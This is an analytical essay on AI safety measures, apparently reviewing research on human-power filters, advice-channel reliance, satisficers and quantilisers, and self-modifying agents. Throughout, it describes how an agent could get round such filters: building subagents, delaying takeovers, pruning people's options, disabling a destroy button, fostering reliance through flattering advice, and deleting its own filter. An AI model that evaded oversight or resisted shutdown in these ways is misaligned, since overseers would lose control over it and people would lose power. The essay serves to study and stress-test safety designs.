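In the main proposal, the agent chooses actions at random, favouring those that lead to higher L. At the setting used in the 2025 experiment, an action that is better by one bit is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham don't want the agent to maximise fully, because the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and a full maximiser might leave those in a terrible state. A human-power filter lacks this precaution, because the agent fully optimises its task among the options that pass the filter.

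Heitzig and Potham tested the main proposal in a small gridworld with one robot, one simulated person, a key, and a locked door that the person can't open. The person wants to reach a square behind the door. The robot isn't told this goal, and every open square counts as a possible one. The software first learned how a person would try to walk to each square, then trained the robot by trial and error to increase the person's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

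It is a nice result, particularly the last step, since nobody told the robot that standing in a doorway gets in the person's way. But the world is tiny, the robot has no task that competes with human power, and there is nothing to build a subagent from. The 2026 paper contains no new experiments but announces a companion paper that will. A filter would also behave differently in this grid. Leaving the door locked takes away nothing the person had, so a filtered robot could ignore the key.

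One of the two passages on constraints is the suggestion, mentioned earlier, that L must never decrease or never fall below its starting value, which may be impossible to satisfy. The other, in an appendix, comes closer to a working filter. An agent would help its current user, but only through actions that pass this test:

E[2^(−L(next state))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(now)) ÷ (1 − γᵣ).

The left-hand side is the discounted sum the agent expects after the action. The right-hand side is what that sum would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever. With one person and the parameters set to 1, an action passes if it keeps the person's long-run power at or above its present level.

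### Building a subagent doesn't hide the loss

Armstrong's trick doesn't work here because these formulas don't refer to the agent's abilities. A subagent is part of the state of the world, and its behaviour helps determine the next state. If the subagent is going to take over a resource, people become less likely to attain goals that need it, so C falls.

In the earlier example, a takeover reduces a person's options from eight to two. If the agent takes over the resource itself, the long-run level is 1 bit. If it builds a subagent that does so one step later, the level is 1.01 bits with γᵣ = 0.99. A filter that rejects one plan will reject the other, as long as the world model predicts what the subagent will do.

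The filter needs to use L, since individual power at one moment can miss a takeover. Suppose the person could reach any of the eight outcomes within three steps, and the subagent acts after ten. Their individual power today is unaffected, because they could reach any outcome before the subagent acts, but L falls because it also counts their power from step ten onwards.

The test doesn't limit how powerful the subagent becomes. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that nobody can use would only delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than people do. A human-power filter would pass every step, because people's options only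 increase. It would also pass a subagent that accumulated resources nobody was using, unless the world model predicted that the subagent would use them to reduce human power.

### Losses that start late

Discounting makes a distant takeover look small. The table gives the long-run level just after the agent builds a subagent that will cut the person's options from eight to two. The calculation uses γᵣ = 0.99, the value in the gridworld experiment.

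| Steps until the subagent takes over | Long-run level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 bits |
| 10 | 1.11 bits |
| 100 | 1.93 bits |
| 500 | 2.97 bits |

With a tolerance of 1 bit, as in the earlier example, the filter allows any takeover at least 110 steps away. Raising γᵣ to 0.999 moves that threshold to 1,099 steps, which helps only if the world model can predict the subagent's behaviour that far ahead.

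A filter with no tolerance rejects all four rows, since even 2.97 is below 3. But a small early gain can offset a large late loss. Suppose the subagent first gives the person a ninth option and only later takes over, leaving them two. If it waits at least 332 steps, the long-run level is above 3 bits and the plan passes even with no tolerance. An agent that seeks control of the resource by permitted means has a reason to look for such a plan, because it may lose little by waiting.

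Heitzig and Potham designed the soft-maximising rule so that delaying every consequence by the same amount doesn't change the odds between actions. They expect this to discourage disempowerment in the far future too. A filter lacks this property because it compares each action with a fixed level, and delaying an action's consequences brings the action closer to that level.

### Which level human power must not fall below

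Now suppose the subagent already exists, perhaps because the world model failed to predict what it would do. It will reduce the person's power from 3 bits to 1, and the agent can't stop it. The table shows how four versions of the filter treat the agent's remaining actions, none of which does further harm. The last column replaces the subagent with a storm that would do the same damage.

| Human power must not fall below | Subagent about to take over | After the takeover | Storm about to hit |
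|---|---|---|---|
| What it would be if the agent did nothing now | All pass | All pass | All pass |
| Its present level | None pass | All pass | None pass |
| Its level at the start | None pass | None pass | None pass |
| What it would be if the agent had never acted | None pass | None pass | All pass |

The first row uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which already includes the loss, as before. If the agent could stop the subagent, this version would permit that but not require it.

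The second row is the rule that power must never decrease, and the appendix test behaves the same way. Both block every option, including doing nothing, while a loss is coming, and once it has happened, the lower level becomes the new baseline. If the agent can stop the subagent, the rule forces it to. But the rule also forces the agent to interfere with people's own decisions, such as the decision to sign the long lease in the earlier example.

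If the limit is the person's starting level of power, then after a storm that nobody could have prevented reduces that power, the agent may take only actions that bring the person back to 3 bits in the long run. If there are no such actions, the agent never has a permitted action again. If there are some, it has to drop its task and work on repairs, which may or may not be what people want from a purchasing agent.

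The two rules also treat gains differently. Suppose the agent lends somebody a tool that doubles their options from eight to sixteen. The "never decrease" rule forbids it to ask for the tool back, so it has a reason not to lend anything. The starting-level rule lets it take away all eight extra options, however much the person has come to rely on them.

Only the inaction baseline, in the last row, distinguishes the subagent from the storm, because the storm would have happened without the agent. The drawback is that the agent has to keep simulating a world in which it never acted, and the simulation becomes less reliable the longer the agent has been acting.

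A rule that L must never decrease has two further problems. Bad luck lowers L whatever the agent has done. And if every action carries some risk of bad luck, no action can guarantee that L won't decrease. The appendix test avoids this by averaging over the possible next states.

The other problem is that the formulas assume a world that ends after finitely many steps. The sum has fewer terms as the end approaches, so L rises even if nothing else changes. With two steps left at 3 bits each, the sum is about 1/8 + 1/8, or 1/4. At the last step, a single term of 1/4 gives the same sum, so the agent could halve the person's options, from eight to about four, without L decreasing. Far from the end, the agent could reduce the person's options only very slightly this way.

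Heitzig and Potham don't specify what the agent should do when no action passes the filter. The obvious fallback is to do nothing, but that is dangerous if the agent is driving a car. The agent could instead take the action with the highest L. It would then be following their main proposal, and acting on a large scale to increase human power, exactly when people's power is under threat.

### Options that people don't know they have

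The subagent that takes over a shared resource but yields to anyone who tries to use it may lower human power, depending on how the agent models the person. Suppose the resource provides eight options and the person knows about only two. If the agent assumes they would try for any of the eight, they have 3 bits of power. If it assumes they would never try for the six they don't know about, they have 1 bit. If it assumes they would try for those six half the time, the sum is 2 + 6 × ¼ = 3.5, which gives 1.8 bits.

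*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, illustrates the problem with an AI that gives somebody a remote control to the universe without telling them what the buttons do.

Heitzig and Potham work through nearly the same case. A robot can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a rational person has 1 bit of power. If it simply does A, they have 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons and privately plans what each will do, the person has to guess, and the sum is 2 × ¼ = ½, which gives −1 bit. Unlabelled buttons therefore score lower than no buttons, so the robot has a reason to label them.

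This result comes from the 2025 version's deliberately cautious assumption that people expect the worst of every action the robot hasn't ruled out by a commitment. But the assumption covers only the robot's own actions. Suppose the robot builds a separate machine with the same two unlabelled buttons and walks away. The machine is now part of the environment, and the basic 2025 model assumes people know how the environment works. Their power is therefore calculated as if they pressed the right button every time, which gives 1 bit, although a real person would still be guessing and would have −1 bit.

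Delegation can therefore hide from this measure that people don't know what the subagent would do for them, though it doesn't hide what the subagent does. A supplement to the 2025 paper extends the formulas to people who see only part of the world, and that version could represent this ignorance. The 2026 paper takes the model of human behaviour as given, so the result depends on whoever supplies that model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

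Modelling people's limitations more accurately gives an agent another way around the filter. Heitzig and Potham show that their agent will avoid offering people too many options, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. If β is the person's degree of rationality, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), or about six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. With these values, a person has 0.65 bits of power when facing twenty options and 1.09 when facing six. An agent, or a subagent acting for it, could therefore remove fourteen of the twenty options and the filter would record a gain in human power. That may be reasonable if the menu is confusing, but it is less so if the fourteen options are the ones that get in the way of the agent's task.

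### What the agent will do later

Every capability figure depends on a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the agent takes control of the resource and expects to hand it over whenever somebody asks. Under this forecast, the person keeps all eight options, so the filter allows the agent to take control. But the forecast may be wrong, because when somebody does ask, a filter with the stepwise baseline lets the agent refuse, since refusing is the same as doing nothing.

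In the main proposal, the agent's forecast of its own behaviour matches what it does. It works backwards from the end of a finite world, calculating at each state what it would do and how much power people would then have. A filtered agent could do the same if, at each state, it discarded the actions that fail, picked the best remaining one for its task, and used that choice in the forecasts for earlier states. It would then predict its own refusal and reject taking control. A designer who used a simpler forecast, such as one that assumes the agent will stay idle or always try to help, would be measuring the power people would have with an agent that behaves differently from the real one. If the agent can rewrite its own code, it also has to predict the policy it would have afterwards.

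Counting the agent's help as part of human power also affects whether people can switch the agent off. Heitzig and Potham give the agent a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In their numerical example, the person has 90 bits of power without the agent's help and 100 with it. The agent leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to use the button on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. It disables the destroy button unless the chance of anyone using it is negligible, because destruction would remove the help for good. A filter using the same figures could reject leaving the destroy button working because that would count as reducing human power. It could also reject handing over to a safer but less helpful successor.

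As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down, or become corrupted and work against human power from then on. Options that depend on its cooperation then count for less. If all eight options required its cooperation, and it assumed a 10 per cent chance of no longer being there to help, the person would have 2.7 bits instead of 3. This covers only the agent itself, so options that depended on a subagent's cooperation would need a similar allowance for the subagent going wrong.

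### Influence that grows with every answer

An alternative is to assume the worst about the AI's behaviour instead of predicting it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines human power as what a person can guarantee whatever the AI does. He applies this definition to an AI that can only give advice, to show how checking each output separately can miss a loss of power that builds up over many outputs.

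The model has one central variable, ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε they do what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Each message can also change how much they rely on the AI:

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε).

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η (unrelated to the parameter in L) is how strongly the message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Oberman gives the example of a person who starts by asking for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later couldn't work out the route alone.

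Suppose that ε is 0.3 and the AI only recommends what the person would have done anyway. Nothing in their life changes, but if the AI turned against them, they could be sure of getting their way in only 70 per cent of their decisions. Oberman's measure includes this 30 per cent loss, which a measure based on predictions of the AI's benevolent behaviour would miss.

A safety check could require that no message change the probabilities of what happens next by more than ε, the probability that the person follows advice. Every message would pass, because if the person follows advice 20 per cent of the time, no advice can shift the probabilities by more than 20 percentage points. Replacing ε with a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a message that recommends exactly what the person was going to do changes nothing now but can still make them more reliant on advice.

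The AI has a reason to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. Oberman assumes that users reward each answer with approval, and that people who rely on the AI more are less critical and approve more. In his worked example, a reliance-building message lowers immediate approval by 0.1 because it is slightly less helpful. If ε starts at zero, the message raises it by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. A message sent in the first round therefore gains 0.097 in later approval if the session has fifteen rounds, which is less than the 0.1 it loses, and 0.102 if the session has sixteen.

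Under the formulas, with no limit on the length of the relationship and ε at about 0.47, the AI sends 64 such messages in a row and then goes back to answering normally. Each message lowers what the person can guarantee by at most one percentage point. A human-power filter that checked messages one at a time, with a tolerance of one percentage point and a stepwise baseline, would pass all 64. The filter would catch the plan if it looked far enough ahead and its world model included the growth of reliance. Oberman's theorem is therefore a problem for short-sighted checks, including any filter that treats people's reliance as fixed.

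Oberman calls the recursion "deliberately a caricature". It reduces trust to one number, although real people trust an assistant about some things and not others. It also leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plans, and he presents no data from real users. But the argument depends mainly on the claim that the AI's own messages change ε, which seems hard to deny.

Oberman then compares two safeguards that the conversation can't change. One caps ε, which limits how much control the person can lose at any moment, but the AI may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. The other resets the relationship every few rounds, such as by wiping the AI's memory. In the worked example, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to build reliance, but it doesn't directly limit how much influence an AI could gain within a session.

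Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost. Oberman gives an example with a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. If ε stays at a cap of 0.05 and the AI always steers towards the bad state, the chance of still being in the good state after fifty rounds is about 8 per cent. He leaves open what kind of safeguard could limit this loss. Of the four filters in the table above, those based on the starting level and on the inaction baseline would keep counting the loss after it had happened. They could prevent it only if the world model represented the advice as the cause.

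## Satisficers and quantilisers that may build a maximiser

The second stage of a human-power filter is a *maximiser*, which takes the best permitted action for the task. Designers could keep the filter but replace the maximiser with something less thorough. Two candidates are the satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, and the quantiliser, which picks at random from the better actions a trusted person might take. The worry is that either might build a maximiser to do the work for it. Researchers have studied these agents without a filter, so any conclusion about filtered agents is an inference from those results.

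### Good enough plans

A *satisficer* has a threshold and accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes one that values paperclips and has a threshold of 9. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser would carry on until it had made as many paperclips as possible from the whole universe.

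Armstrong argues that this modesty may not last. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser in charge, unless others punish maximisers. A satisficer with a plan that reaches its threshold could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the planning to the maximiser. This is easier than carrying out the original plan when that plan is complicated and the change of code is simple.

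The argument also applies to subagents. One reader commented that an effective way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has enough and stops.

Armstrong's argument shows that building a maximiser is usually an acceptable plan for a satisficer. Despite the title, it doesn't show that satisficers want to do this. A satisficer is indifferent between acceptable plans, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition doesn't specify. If it searches from the simplest plan upwards and stops at the first acceptable one, it may soon reach "hand the job to a maximiser". If it starts with the plans that people usually follow, it may stop before it considers that one.

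A satisficer can sometimes reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A reader called BruceyB imagined a game show in which a coin toss decides whether a satisficer gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. If its threshold is 9 and it always takes the first acceptable offer, it will take the 9, so its expected total is 8.5. As a maximiser it would hold out for 10, which raises its expected total to 9. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer which chose a whole strategy at the start, instead of one move at a time, could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself.

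Some readers wanted to cap the utility itself, so that the tenth paperclip is worth nothing. A satisficer with a threshold of 9 will accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The cap fixes this, since an agent with capped utility would value that gamble at almost nothing. But the capped agent is still a maximiser, so it has a reason to keep counting its nine paperclips to be more certain they are there, and to remove anything that might threaten them.

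In the example with invented numbers, a one-step filter rejected the takeover but allowed the subagent, which was worth 9. If there is also an ordinary plan worth 6 that harms nobody, a maximiser still builds the subagent. A satisficer that chooses among acceptable plans with equal probability builds it half the time if its threshold is 5, and every time if its threshold is 7.

### Counting goals

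Even a satisficer that chooses at random may lean towards gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost eats Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is equally likely to pick any ending worth at least 3.

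- If the ghost is worth 0 (two of the six assignments), Pac-Man always survives.
- In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are both acceptable, so he survives half the time.

He is not more likely to die than to survive in any assignment. Survival is favoured because it leads to two endings, while the ghost leads to one.

The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B, that contains *n* copies of A. A copy is what A becomes when some outcomes swap labels in a way that leaves the full list of options unchanged. When any utility function's values are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, the shuffled versions that make B more likely than A outnumber those that make A more likely by at least *n* to one. Outcomes that an agent can reach only by staying active or gaining resources usually form the larger set, so most shuffled goals favour gaining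 power.

The theorem covers satisficers that choose evenly among acceptable options, and any other rule based only on expected utility. It even covers agents that try to get the lowest utility, so the tendency has little to do with how hard an agent tries. But it assumes finitely many options with the right symmetry, and it counts every shuffled version of a goal equally, although designers don't pick goals by shuffling. It also applies only to agents that can steer towards final outcomes. An agent that presses buttons at random in Pac-Man mostly can't do this, because Pac-Man gets eaten.

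A filter changes which options are counted. One that catches the obvious power-seeking plans but misses subagents could leave, for example, two outcomes that the agent can reach by ordinary means and six that it can reach only through a subagent. The six contain three copies of the two, so among shuffled goals, those that make a satisficer more likely to use the subagent outnumber those that make it less likely by at least three to one.

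### Quantilisers and their bound

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution D, which gives the probability of each action if, say, a careful person were doing the job. It ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of D's probability, and picks one of them at random, weighted by D. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 per cent of what the person might have done.

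The actions it keeps become 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. (An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between.) So if Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*,

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) ÷ *q*.

Let c(*a*) be the expected harm that follows from *a*, with c never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under D.

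The expected harm from a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 is therefore at most 100 times the expected harm from the trusted person. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

This bound includes harm done by subagents, because c(*a*) counts everything that follows from the action. If the action is to run a program, c(*a*) includes any harm the program does later. Unlike the protection from a human-power filter, the bound still holds if the quantiliser's world model is wrong, because a bad model changes the ranking of actions but can't raise any action's probability above D(*a*) ÷ *q*.

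MIRI uses this to answer the worry that a satisficer may build a maximiser. Building a maximiser is often a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under D, the quantiliser will rarely or never do it. How unlikely it is depends on whose behaviour D describes. Starting an autonomous program would be bizarre for a shop assistant but may be routine for a software engineer, in which case the bound allows the quantiliser to do it often.

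Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilisers only if the base distribution D is uniform, which would make the agent as willing to try a strange action as a normal one. The theorem doesn't cover a distribution based on human behaviour, because shuffling the utilities changes which actions score well but not which ones people take.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose one in a million trusted actions starts an uncontrolled successor, perhaps because people occasionally run code they haven't checked. With *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one per decision. The chance reaches that limit if starting the successor ranks in the top 1 per cent of actions for the task, which is plausible if the successor would be good at the task.

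Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the trusted person. One bad draw is enough, because an uncontrolled successor remains even if later decisions turn out well.

The risk is greater if starting the successor takes several steps. Suppose it takes three in a row, and a trusted person takes each with probability 1 in 100. The person completes all three once in a million tries, as before. But a quantiliser that chooses one step at a time may multiply the probability of each step by up to 100, raising it to 1. If each step ranks at the top when its turn comes, the quantiliser is certain to start the successor. MIRI says Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. This weakness matters here because building a subagent usually takes many small steps.

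The agent could instead rank whole plans and choose once. The three steps then count as a single option with a trusted probability of 1 in a million, and the limit returns to 1 in 10,000. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so searching through them soon becomes impractical.

### Harms that benefits hide

For the bound to be useful, trusted actions must also do little harm on average, without subtracting benefits from harms. Suppose half of all trusted actions raise somebody's power by 1 bit and half lower it by 1 bit. The average change is zero, but a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 could choose only from the harmful half if those actions suited its task better. If we count only losses, the average for trusted actions is half a bit, so at *q* = 0.01 the bound allows an expected loss of 50 bits, which gives no protection to a person who has only 3.

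Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out the general form of this limit. He splits what the designers want into an explicit reward, which the agent receives, and an implicit part that they left out. The trusted demonstrations average at least −*k* on the implicit part. If that part is never positive, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q*. If the implicit part can be as high as a positive number *c*, the guarantee drops by a further *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If the implicit part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation of the demonstrations still has a guarantee.

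Carey also trained quantilisers on three simulated tasks that had misleading rewards and gave the agent no way to build anything. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers beat the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied to only one task, a pinball game where imitation did better, and even there the proof doesn't transfer exactly, because a trained quantiliser learns from samples of D and only approximates the ideal rule.

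### Aiming for a target

A satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, including the maximum. SatisfIA, a volunteer project that Heitzig leads, instead studies agents that try to hit a target, which it calls an *aspiration*. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity *equal* a given number.

The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action. At each step it picks one action that would undershoot or just meet the target and another that would meet or overshoot it, then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the expected total equal the target. If the target is 10 apples and the two actions lead to 6 and 12 on average, it takes the second with probability 2/3. It then adjusts the target for the next step. The project proves that the expected total exactly equals the original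 target if the world model is correct and that target was reachable at the start.

An agent that hits its target isn't necessarily safe. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level, and does so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent could use subagents in the same way. If a maximising subagent would collect 100 apples and doing nothing yields none, an agent with a target of 10 apples can meet it exactly, on average, by building the subagent one time in ten.

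A target is useful because many different policies usually meet it, so the designers can choose among them on safety grounds. One suggestion is to discard actions that do badly on one safety measure, then on the next, and finally to choose at random with a preference for actions that do well on the last. This resembles a human-power filter with a softer second stage. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several targets at once. Human power could be one of them, but a target of 3 bits in expectation would allow an even gamble between 6 bits and none.

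Good safety measures are hard to choose. SatisfIA tested two simple ones, both meant to prevent extreme actions, on an agent that had a week to collect 14 apples and could take at most six a day. Under one measure the agent took six apples on each of the first two days, and under the other it did nothing for four days and then rushed. The project attributes these results to both measures looking only one step ahead.

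SatisfIA has so far done little to address agents that build other agents. In a footnote, the project acknowledges that an agent might have another agent do the maximising. It suggests an extra rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents", but leaves this outside its present scope. Such a rule would need a test for whether a subagent is maximising, which raises the difficulty Armstrong had in telling a subagent from a boulder.

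### What comes after the filter

Suppose a filter blocks every action that reduces human power, except one that starts a successor without the filter. This action is the best one for the task, and trusted people take it once in a million decisions. The filter removes so few of the trusted people's actions that the distribution of those actions, D, hardly changes.

| Rule for choosing among permitted actions | Chance of starting the successor, per decision |
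|---|---|
| Maximiser | Certain |
| Satisficer, picking evenly among 1,000 acceptable actions | 1 in 1,000 |
| Quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Imitation of trusted people (*q* = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The maximiser seeks out the gap, so a filter in front of it has to judge correctly every action that would help with the task. The satisficer's chance of using a gap depends on how many of the acceptable actions do so. If 900 of the 1,000 acceptable actions start some variant of the successor, the chance is 90 per cent. Only the quantiliser has a limit on this chance that holds however large the gap's reward is and however many variants there are, as long as trusted people rarely start any of them.

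A strict filter loosens that limit. If it discards 90 per cent of what trusted people would do, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely before the quantiliser chooses among them, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. A designer who wants much better results than people achieve also has to lower *q*, which loosens the limit further. At *q* = 0.000001, the quantiliser starts the successor every time.

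## Agents that can rewrite their own policy or goals

An agent that can edit its own code may not need a subagent to get around its filter. It could change its *policy*, the rule that picks its action in each situation, or its *utility function*, the score it gives to outcomes. It could also delete the filter and leave both unchanged.

According to an argument from the 2000s, a capable agent will protect its utility function, because changing it would make the agent less likely to achieve its current goals. Researchers have since proved a version of this, but the proof covers only what the utility function contains, and a filter against reducing human power is normally not part of it.

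### Why an agent would protect its goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification. A chess-playing agent, for example, would reject a change that made it care about draughts as well, because it judges the change by its current goal and would play less chess afterwards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, has a harsher example, in which an arsonist gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books.

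Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*. He applies it only to final goals, since an agent will drop an intermediate goal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final ones. For software agents, he thinks preserving final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because the survival of a particular copy matters little as long as some copy still has the goal.

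Both writers list exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage if that part will probably never matter. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also change its goals because others can see them. For example, an agent that expects blackmail could gain by giving itself a strong aversion to paying and making sure that blackmailers know.

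Omohundro was much less optimistic about restrictions that designers place around an agent. He argued that if changing its code would help an agent achieve its goals, it will look for a way around an operating-system barrier that prevents the change. If designers instead gave it a kind of revulsion at changing its code, it might build proxy agents to run the changed computations, or write an interpreter on top of its existing code and make the changes there. An agent could get around a human-power filter in the same ways if its goals don't include what the filter protects.

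### A model in which every action includes an edit

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. At each step of its model, the agent picks both a *world action*, such as a chess move, and the policy it will use at the next step. It can stay as it is by picking its current policy again. The environment then returns a *percept*, which is whatever the agent observes. In another version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead of its next policy, and its later self does whatever is best according to that function.

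The agent can modify itself in any way at any step. This assumption deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do, because an agent that declines to harm itself when every edit is available will also decline when only some are.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, discounted by γ per step, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

The agent can predict its future in two ways. An *ignorant* forecast assumes that the present policy will choose every later action, even if the agent is about to replace it. A *realistic* forecast assumes that each later action comes from the policy the agent will have by then. If the agent takes world action *a* after history *h* and installs policy π′, the realistic value of that choice is

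Q(*h*, *a*, π′) = E[*u* + γ × V(next history, π′)].

Here *u* is the utility of the current step and V is the total utility expected afterwards. The ignorant version replaces π′ with the current policy, so the edit does not change the value.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. Its utility function equals the reward it receives for legal moves and for winning. Then it discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it type a command setting its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board.

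The table compares three kinds of agent that have this option. The figures are invented and assume that γ = 0.9, that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, and that earnings drop to 0.1 per step once the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another.

| Agent | How it values the future | Leave the utility function alone | Set it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at each later step | 5 | 10 |
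| Ignorant | By its present utility function, with an ignorant forecast | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, with a realistic forecast | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting the function to 1 is always optimal for such an agent, because nothing can beat the maximum score at every step. Afterwards the agent may care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off.

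The ignorant agent provably assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification, so it could damage itself by accident. A Mars rover might drive into a rock and wreck its computer, having predicted that it would keep choosing its actions as well as before.

Only the realistic agent has a reason not to change its utility function. The 1.4 in the table is the sum of 0.5 for one more step of good play and 0.9 × 1 for a discounted future of bad play.

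### What the main theorem guarantees

Let π₁ be the policy that a realistic agent starts with and πₜ the policy it has at step *t*, after any edits. The main theorem states that at every step, along the history *h* that the agent's own actions produce,

Q₁(*h*, πₜ) = Q₁(*h*, π₁),

where Q₁ is the realistic value under the original utility function. Whatever the agent has turned itself into, its next action is as good by its original goals as the action its original policy would have chosen.

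The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would do worse than the old one after some possible percept. Installing it would give a lower expected total than keeping the old policy, so an agent that chooses optimally won't install it. The same argument applies at every later step.

The theorem depends on four assumptions:

- Utility and beliefs don't depend on modifications. Two histories with the same world actions and percepts get the same utility, whatever edits the agent made along the way.
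- The initial policy is exactly optimal by the realistic value.
- The agent knows which policy or utility function each of its actions will install.
- The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches. An edited policy may behave badly in a situation that should never arise.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, add the correction that the equality holds with probability one, not in every conceivable case. The difference seems to matter only for percepts that the agent considers impossible.

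One advantage of the assumption about modifications is that designers needn't penalize self-modification in the utility function. Such a penalty would be awkward because some edits are useful. For example, an agent that finds a faster way to compute the same moves should be free to adopt it.

Everitt and colleagues also list problems that the theorem leaves open. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the utility function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that would change the agent's observations but not its utility function.

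### A filter is a cost to the optimiser

Everitt and colleagues don't discuss filters, so applying their model to one takes some inference. Suppose an agent's utility function measures only the task and stays the same whether or not the agent removes its filter. The agent expects a utility of 6 if it keeps the filter and 10 if it removes it, minus 1 for the act of removing it. Removal therefore yields 9, so the agent removes the filter unless something screens the modification itself.

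The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the agent's initial policy is optimal. A filtered agent's policy isn't, since the filter makes it give up plans that its utility function ranks higher. A realistic agent judges edits to itself by how well they serve its task, which leads it to keep its goals but also to drop the filter.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Designers often make a learning agent explore, which means trying actions that look worse in case its world model is wrong. Exploration usually lowers the agent's estimate of its expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Like the filter, the exploration rule is something designers want but don't include in the utility function.

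An agent can lose its ability to learn in a similar way. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyses an agent that edits itself only if it can prove that the edit raises its utility. An edit may pass this test because it helps the agent fit past data better, yet widen the agent's range of possible models so much that new data no longer reliably picks out a good one. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes that a limited number of corrections from people may then stop having a general effect, even though every edit in the sequence was rational by the agent's own test.

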